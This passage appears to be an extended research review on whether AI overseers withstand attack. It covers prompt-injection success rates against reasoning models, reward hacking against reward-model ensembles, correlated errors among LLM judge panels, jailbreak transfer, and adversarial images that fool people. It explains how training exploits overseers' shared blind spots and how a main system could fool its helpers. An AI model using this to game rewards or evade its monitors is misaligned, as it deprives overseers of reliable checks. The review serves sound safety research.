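If each token takes one call and each call fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A vote fails only if most of its members fail, but here one bad call is enough, so every extra call gives the attacker another chance.

The risk of showing a model's reasoning depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in the reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm, since the model can still reject it. Hiding the reasoning only partly protects secrets, because participants in a public competition extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

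Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models call outside tools while reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%.

### Measurements on 2026 models

Results on newer models are mixed, and the effects of reasoning are mostly small. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used the same trained attacker to test prompt injection against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at three reasoning settings. *RedPhys* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reasoning off and on. The table gives the attackers' success rates.

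| Model and attack | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one attempt | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ten attempts | 48.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, planted text | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, most successful image attack | 53.1% | 53.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, going from the lowest setting to the highest cut the attacker's success by about a tenth. An attacker can make up for that with one more attempt, since nine further attempts at the highest setting added 26 points, an average of nearly three each. The attacker hadn't trained separately for each setting, so the small gain in robustness may be partly due to its failure to adapt.

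For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning made planted text considerably more effective. *RedPhys* can't show how this effect changes with the amount of reasoning, because the medium and high settings both produced answers of about 2,000 tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 shows a small effect in the same direction. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on the model in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning on and no safeguards. Safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5%, and also turning reasoning off apparently reduced it to zero across 129 test environments.

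Two studies found clearer benefits. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) compared one model with and without extended reasoning and found that it was substantially more robust with extended reasoning, though attacks aimed at the reasoning itself can reverse the benefit.

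A model's training seems to affect its robustness much more than how long it reasons. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models in a public competition. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its general ability did. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred to 44% to 81% of others, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

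### How fast the attacker's cost grows

In Go, an attacker who trains against a program that searches more has to run the extra search in every training game. When the target searched four times as much, with 1,024 visits, the new attacker in the nine-round experiment needed slightly more than four times as much training. The attacker's computation therefore grew roughly in proportion to the defender's, at least up to that point. However, the attacker trains only once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

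Proportional growth in the attacker's work could still meet Christiano's goal of doubling that work each round, if training the network on the search results let the defender run each round with little compute. KataGo was trained on search results throughout, and an attacker with a seventh of its compute still beat it. Training on search results can remove only mistakes that the search corrects, in positions that come up during training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program playing only against itself never learns to judge rings, because neither side has any reason to exploit them.

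For reasoning models, the best evidence that longer reasoning makes attacks harder is that the number of human attempts doubled, which is a constant factor over the whole range tested. The later result on GPT-5.6 Terra amounts to less than one extra attempt. Longer reasoning has no measurable benefit when the rule is ambiguous, and it reduces the effort an attack takes when the reasoning is visible or can trigger actions. Attack success falls towards zero when the rules are clear, but those tests held the attacker's effort fixed and gave the automated attacker at most 25 attempts, so they don't show how much effort would restore its success.

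In both cases, extra calls help when they can check the answer against something outside the attacker's control, such as a captured stone or an explicit instruction, but they help little when every call relies on the same mistaken judgment. Wu and colleagues leave open whether splitting the same budget among several separate chains of reasoning and taking a vote would be safer. Each chain would still read all of the attacker's text.

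## Panels of language models as overseers

Developers use language models to judge the outputs of other language models, both to compare systems and to decide what a model in training should learn. Using a panel of several judges is an obvious way to compensate for the blind spots of one. However, most of the evidence on ensembles under attack comes from image classifiers, and judging text differs from labelling pictures in ways that could help either attackers or defenders.

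Text is harder to attack than images in one respect, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word, and so can't take tiny steps along a gradient. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini compared an image classifier's input, about a million continuous numbers, with a text of perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possibilities. He thought the smaller space might make text much easier to defend.

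Other differences help the attacker, whose closest equivalent of an adversarial example is a bad output that the overseer approves. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. The attacker, whether a model or a person, also writes the whole output, so splitting it among calls, as the defense for retrieved passages did, gives no guarantee.

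People often disagree about whether an output is bad. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. Panel members are also often related, since many ensembles consist of copies of one model pretrained to predict text, each then trained a little further to judge outputs.

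The attacker can be the training process as well as a person. When a model is rewarded for outputs that an overseer approves of, training searches for the overseer's blind spots.

### Training against several reward models

The overseer in such training is often a reward model, a network that scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. It learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the second with probability

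1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)),

so a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores. Past a certain point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring this at scale, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It labelled the pairs used to train much smaller reward models, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five small models that started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples.

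The researchers optimized against these ensembles with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, up to 12,500 in these tests, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself and can include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

They compared three aggregation rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

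average − λ × variance.

Suppose the five members score a bad answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score a decent answer 1.5. The bad answer wins on average score, 2 to 1.5, but loses on lowest score, 1 to 1.5. It also loses if the panel subtracts λ times the variance from the average. Its variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 its penalized score is 0, while the decent answer's stays at 1.5.

Under best-of-n sampling, all three rules gave better answers than a single reward model on average, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization even at 12,500 answers, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably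 reduced the quality of the answers.

With noisy labels, disagreement among the panel's members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained against their average, but only about 20% when training penalized disagreement. Without the penalty, the language model had evidently been exploiting individual members. Four members generally did better than three, but a fifth added little.

There are two reasons for caution. If all five small models learned an odd preference from the large one, the test counted that preference as true quality. The search also used only 12,500 draws, 1/8,000 of the 100 million that Christiano guessed a careful human could withstand.

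### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on real human preferences and came to a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They trained each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

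The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model overrated each other's choices, so part of their error came from the model they shared. Measuring accuracy on ordinary data did not reveal this.

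Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In a best-of-n test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting model 90% of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they shared pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used. In reinforcement learning, cases where scores rose while quality fell were most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

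The larger reward model, which served as the first judge, had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model that had never seen those data, detected more reward hacking when it replaced the reward model as judge. The reward model had apparently made some of the same errors as the ensembles and so failed to detect them.

The choice of aggregation rule made little difference here. Averaging usually came at or near the top, and taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules. A rule that penalizes disagreement can only help where the members disagree, and on some errors they all agreed:

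- For an assistant's replies, the share written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied far more of the original text.
- Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims little has little to get wrong.

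Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between the good and bad answers in their training data. Training a language model against the ensemble pushes its outputs far from those examples, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way. As with the image ensembles, combining members removed the errors peculiar to one of them, but the search then found the errors they shared.

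Some later work has tried to make ensembles use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs, including one in which the members share every layer except the last, and another that gives each member its own small set of adjustments and resists reward hacking better. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers reduced overoptimization about as well as three complete reward models. This is less surprising if the three complete models started from the same pretrained network, as they seem to have.

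### How often language models make the same mistakes

A panel could instead use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

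Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may not reflect shared error. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right one and be counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would make up a larger share of the "errors" of the most accurate models, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 60% and 33%.

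Kim and colleagues also had the best model from each company grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. A judge that grades this way accepts any mistake it would have made itself, so these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same bias with a finer measure of similarity:

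κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.46. This example uses only the models' final answers, while the full measure uses the probabilities they give to every option.

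Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

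Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They note that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from judging an essay or a computer program. Still, the trend suggests that better models will not make more independent judges.

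### What nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story better. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

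To express the overlap in the judges' errors, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The expression under the square root in the linear toy model was the same, with the cosine between weight vectors in place of φ. On the first of the three datasets φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with what independent judges of the same quality would have achieved.

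| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (estimate) | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% | 2.48 |

The best judge alone matched or beat the panel each time, although a user would first have to know which judge that was. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of their error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

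Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 290 of those labels were correct. A panel that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have been wrong on about 9% of them. Someone choosing items at random would have needed about 35 tries to find one that all nine gave the same wrong label. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so the error rate would be lower on clearer questions, but overseers will also face disputed cases.

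*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) obtained a slightly higher figure for a different panel, whose ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Model family made a clear difference on one dataset, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36.

All of these errors happened by accident. Even if they had been nearly independent, a search against the whole panel might still have found outputs that fooled every judge, as it did with the image networks trained to differ.

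### Repeating one checker

Identical checkers can still disagree if each call involves some randomness. In the scheme by Watts and Sokol, the system regenerates an output unless at least k of n calls to the same checker approve it. If each call approves a given output with probability a, the output passes with probability

Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i calls out of n. As n grows, a small difference in approval rates becomes a large difference in the chance of passing.

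In one test, a model gave a wrong answer to a maths problem 62 times out of 100 after a user insisted that its answer was wrong. Checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the answers the system accepted were wrong, and the system cost 6.6 times as much as generating an answer without checking. In the other test, a customer-service bot gave away a secret in 22% of its replies to one hostile message, and six checkers reduced that to 3.2%. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predicted failure rates match its formula only if three are enough.

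From these data, Watts and Sokol estimate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 109 times the cost without checking in the first test and 160 times in the second. They prove that failures can fall exponentially with cost if, of all the outputs the generator might produce, the one checkers approve most often is safe. They concede that nobody can guarantee this condition with so many possible outputs. Their estimates rest on 100 sampled answers in one test and 50 in the other, which provide almost no information about an output that appears once in a million.

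Suppose checkers approve a rare bad answer 90% of the time and good answers 73% of the time. With 100 checkers and a threshold of 80 approvals, a good answer passes about 7% of the time and the bad one almost always does. The bad answer is therefore about 14 times more common among accepted outputs than it was before filtering. Lowering the threshold to 50 lets through nearly all the good answers, but also the bad one. No threshold removes the bad answer while keeping the good ones, and adding checkers only applies their mistaken preference more consistently. If the generator learns from the checkers' approval, it will produce the bad answer more and more often.

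The scheme is a good example of reliability amplification, and the two tests suggest it works well for that purpose. Security amplification would need something that makes the persuasive bad answer harder to find.

### Conflicting evidence on transfer

If attacks on one language model seldom worked on others, a panel of different models might still stop an attacker who had access to only one of them. The evidence on whether attacks transfer is mixed. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues reported that text optimized on open models could make several commercial chatbots comply with requests they normally refused, though success varied greatly between chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) tested this kind of attack on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. It also found that some kinds of safety training made models much harder to attack directly.

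Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make vision-language models, which read both pictures and text, comply with harmful requests. Across more than 40 models, images optimized against one or several models worked on those models but hardly ever on others, unless the models were almost identical. But perturbed pictures that make commercial models misdescribe what they show transfer very well. Much of this difference probably comes from the attacks' goals, because models trained on the same kinds of pictures have to learn similar ways of recognising objects, whereas each developer trains its model to refuse requests in its own way.

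An attack that works on one judge in a panel may or may not work on the others, depending on the weakness it exploits. Many models seem to learn a preference for long answers or lists from similar data, so an attack that exploits this preference would probably transfer. A strange string of characters that disrupts one model's scoring may well not affect the others.

The low transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found protects a panel less than it seems to, because an attacker with access to every member could still optimize against all of them at once. It helps when the defender can keep at least some members private. Even then, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is discouraging, since its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published language-model defenses tested.

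### Whether overseers have to withstand attack

In an exchange with Paul Christiano about security amplification, Wei Dai hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary, because an attacker much cleverer than the defender can always find a way to win, even if it has to break into the building. He would be satisfied with a system that withstood attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power.

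Dai didn't see how limiting the attacker made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but nobody knows how to state "no smarter than the best available AI" precisely enough for a proof. The other is to find the weaknesses before the attacker does, but the defender has to find all of them, so this fails if the attacker is even slightly cleverer.

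Christiano thought adversarial training was the only serious candidate, with a red team (people or AI systems that look for failures) supplying the examples. Dai objected that any red team finds only the kinds of weakness it is good at finding. The red team also relies on a human to judge what counts as a catastrophic failure, and the human won't recognise some failures. Christiano answered with security amplification, but said he didn't have a solution, only an approach that people could either get to work or find unworkable.

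The reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found were easy for people to spot, so a human overseer could have corrected them. But the researchers had to look for them by hand, and five reward models had not penalized them. This is close to the situation that worried Dai. Christiano's approach needs most inputs to be safe at the start. Overoptimization within 12,500 ordinary samples suggests that the single reward models tested didn't meet this condition, though they were small and far less capable than current models.

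In his talk, Carlini describes a different difficulty, knowing whether a defense has worked. For images, the attacker's goal is simple to write down, gradients lead towards it, and he said he could test a new defense in two days. He showed a published defense on which the standard attack raised the model's accuracy instead of lowering it. Reversing the direction of the attack, which took a one-character change in the code, cut accuracy from 92% to 5%. By his count, researchers had written about 9,000 papers on this problem, and they had made only limited progress.

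Text may be easier to defend, but Carlini thought text defenses were much harder to evaluate. No formula determines whether a model has given dangerous help, and the search for attacks has to work without ordinary gradients. He doubted that anyone knew how to test a language-model defense properly. A panel of judges that survives testing could therefore be robust, or it could have been tested only against weak attacks. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first.

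FAR AI, the nonprofit whose researchers took part in the attacks on KataGo, tried to work out which alignment methods require this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) separates the main system from the "helpers" that train or check it, and rates the risk by how easily the main system could exploit a helper and how much it would gain by doing so. It rates the risk as high for training against a reward model, because the main system can earn reward by fooling the helper, and also for methods that use AI to assist the human judge. Learning to imitate people has low to medium risk because there is no judge to fool, but it yields roughly human ability at best.

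Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model answers questions with help from copies of itself and then learns to imitate the result, was rated medium. If the model's goal is to give good answers, it has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would mislead them. But it is also well placed to find their weaknesses, and one corrupted answer could corrupt the others.

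More than three years ago, researchers at FAR AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, 45% that it would happen later, and 35% that it never would. They still saw some room for optimism, since an overseer may be able to tolerate many small mistakes as long as it avoids catastrophic ones. People can also correct the overseer during training if they notice the problem in time.

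They preferred methods that still work when some helpers fail. One proposal is to periodically return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it with the current overseer, which then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick. Another is to use several different kinds of helpers and treat a warning from any one of them as a reason to stop. They warned against simply trusting an ensemble's output, because adversarial examples transfer between models and the main system could combine several of them.

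Different kinds of overseers are ones that check the main system in different ways, not just models from different companies reading the same text. One overseer might search for inputs that make the main system misbehave, while another inspects its internal workings. The main system controls its outputs directly but can influence its own weights only indirectly, so an overseer that examines the weights should be harder to fool. The weak point is likely to be the developer's response to an alarm. A developer who has spent a great deal on a system will probably adjust the training and try again, and each new attempt gives the system another chance to get past every overseer.

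## Experiments on whether adversarial inputs transfer to people

A developer who doesn't trust a panel of models can have a person check its answers. This helps only if the person's errors differ from the panel's. Suppose the person misjudges 5% of ordinary inputs but 60% of the inputs that fool the panel. Then 60% of the successful attacks would get past the person, and the developer couldn't have predicted this from the person's record on ordinary inputs.

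An attacker can't compute gradients through a person or send them thousands of queries, so the obvious method is to build an adversarial example against neural networks and hope that it transfers to people. Researchers have tested this mostly with images.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern that cut short further processing. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two labels, which were "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage", depending on the session. People make mistakes at that speed even on ordinary pictures, so a small additional effect becomes measurable.

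The researchers optimized each perturbation against ten image classifiers at once, with a blurring step that imitates the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of view. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for small photographs. People could see the perturbation, but the researchers judged that anyone with enough time would still recognise the original animal or vegetable.

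Any visible damage to a picture might cause errors, so the experiment also included pictures with the perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Two networks that weren't used to find the perturbations misclassified 57% to 89% of the adversarial examples and at most 1.5% of the flipped controls.

People also made more errors on the adversarial examples than on the controls, but the difference was far smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalyzed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, or about 0.66 standard deviations. Most participants worked on more than one pair of labels. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial examples in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant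 and label pair, where chance alone would give about half.

Another control tested whether the perturbation pushes people towards the attacker's label or just makes the image harder to recognize. Participants saw, for instance, an airplane with a perturbation of size 40/255 towards "dog", and had to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of labels, they chose the attacker's label significantly more than half the time.

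Elsayed and colleagues expected their pictures not to fool people who had no time limit, but checked this only with an email survey of 13 participants about one image. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog images. The error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial examples and 8.9% on the controls. They concede that some of the difference may be because the perturbation covers the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped perturbation would not.

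### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

Most attacks on networks use perturbations smaller than 32/255. In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues limited the change to between 2/255 and 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat.

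In the first of these experiments, with 389 people, the picture already showed a cat. One version had a perturbation that made networks more confident of this, and the other had one that made them less confident. In the second, with 396 people, the picture showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. In the third, with another 389 people, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers for the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the less damaged picture.

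People's choices matched the networks' 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at 2/255. At that size in the third experiment, people made the choice the attacker intended 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to build the perturbations.

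A majority vote would enlarge this bias, as it does for model calls that are more often wrong than right. With 101 independent people, 52% would become about 66%. But this works only because the question has no correct answer to pull people the other way, since neither version of an omelette is a cat. People made relatively few errors when the researchers asked them to classify single pictures altered by 16/255.

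That last result is relevant to the attacks on commercial multimodal models, whose perturbations at 16/255 began to look like the attacker's chosen object. People would probably still name the original object in most of those pictures, but the evidence is indirect because those attacks used 12 surrogate models and these experiments used six.

### Guessing what the machine sees

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 1,800 participants pictures that networks had misclassified. In most of the eight experiments, participants guessed which label the network had given. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a search had refined until a network confidently labeled them as, for example, a bagel. These have no correct label, and no perturbation budget because there is no original picture. Other pictures were closer to ordinary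 adversarial examples, such as digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered and photographs with about 2% altered.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, which was the great majority each time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) uses the same data to report how often people agreed with the network on average.

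| Pictures | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

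The two measures differ so much because someone who matches the network on two of 48 pictures is already above chance. By the original count, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing with the network even if blindfolded. In the two versions of the 48-label experiment, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

In their own tests, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the fooling patterns, each with four labels to choose from. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a colour or shape with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People had apparently been ruling out the labels that obviously didn't fit. Another test used 20 patterns that ten networks classified with high agreement. Pairs of networks gave the same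 label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. So for pictures of this kind, fooling many networks doesn't predict fooling a person.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. A classifier can't express this distinction because it must pick a label, and their participants couldn't express it either. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda image.

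### Perturbations built on adversarially trained networks

The largest effects on people came from a different kind of surrogate, adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, built perturbations on one ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds without a masking pattern, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as "dog", "bird" and "crab", with no time limit.

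The researchers limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, that is a change of about 20/255 to each. This limit is about five times the length of the longest perturbation that RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows, but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of this length doesn't stop people recognising an image.

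Perturbations built on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations built on the best adversarially trained network changed people's answers so that about 90% no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same perturbation size, had no effect. The untargeted effect hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse.

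Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the original photograph. But if most people see a cat in an altered photograph of a dog, the picture may now show a cat, even though the change is fairly small, and the people and the network may both be right. The experiment shows that adversarially trained networks and people respond to some of the same changes, but not that both get the answer wrong.

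A human reviewer adds the most protection to a panel of ordinary networks, because most perturbations that fool these networks don't affect people. Adversarially trained networks resist small perturbations better, but the perturbations that do affect them are more likely to affect people too.

Adversarially trained networks still don't classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that two such networks confidently labeled differently. They searched the inputs of an image generator instead of altering photographs, so no perturbation budget applied. One network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels at their own pace, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

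Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every human answer matched exactly one of the two disagreeing networks, but the figures do show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. People mostly agreed with one another, and a person's answer matched the majority of the other nine judges 85% to 87% of the time. On many of these pictures, a person would therefore have caught a confident mistake by a network trained to resist attacks.

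The researchers also tested 17 adversarially trained networks that the search had not used. On average, a network agreed with a person 67.3% of the time and with another network 67.2% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. By this measure, a person added to a panel of such networks would introduce about as much disagreement as another network.

### From a biased choice to a wrong verdict

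In the experiments with the smallest perturbations, people were asked which of two omelette images looked more like a cat, not whether either was a cat. A slight perturbation can decide that choice because nothing else favors either image. Similarly, people shown an airplane had to call it a cat or a dog. The bias was significant among their faster answers but not among their slowest.

An error made after deliberation is different, because the person has the right answer available and can look again or enlarge the picture. The closest evidence for such errors is the untimed test with cats and dogs, where errors rose by 4.6 points, but it offered only two labels and used a large perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues let participants take their time to answer, but the picture had disappeared by then.

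People are less good at noticing that someone has altered a picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that participants who knew some pictures had been altered to fool vision-language models flagged 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 people with a machine-learning background detected its altered patches in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for patches from an older method. Someone who misses the perturbation will usually still recognise the picture, so a human check should require people to judge what the picture shows, not only whether it looks suspicious.

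These experiments also test people only with inputs designed to fool models, not with inputs optimized against people directly. Reznik and colleagues note that people may have weaknesses of their own that remain hidden because it is so difficult to search for them in an individual observer. The nearest attempt that Veerabadran and colleagues describe is a 2020 study by Yuan and others, who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The changes had the predicted effect on both monkeys and people, although they were not subtle.

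These experiments are little evidence of how well a person can judge an AI system's arguments. Extra time may help people with altered photographs because they can take in more of the original picture. Extra time with a misleading argument may also help a person find the flaw, but everything they are reading comes from the attacker. That situation is closer to Christiano's example, in which the same clever argument for sabotage persuades ten copies of himself, and no experiment with pictures tests it.
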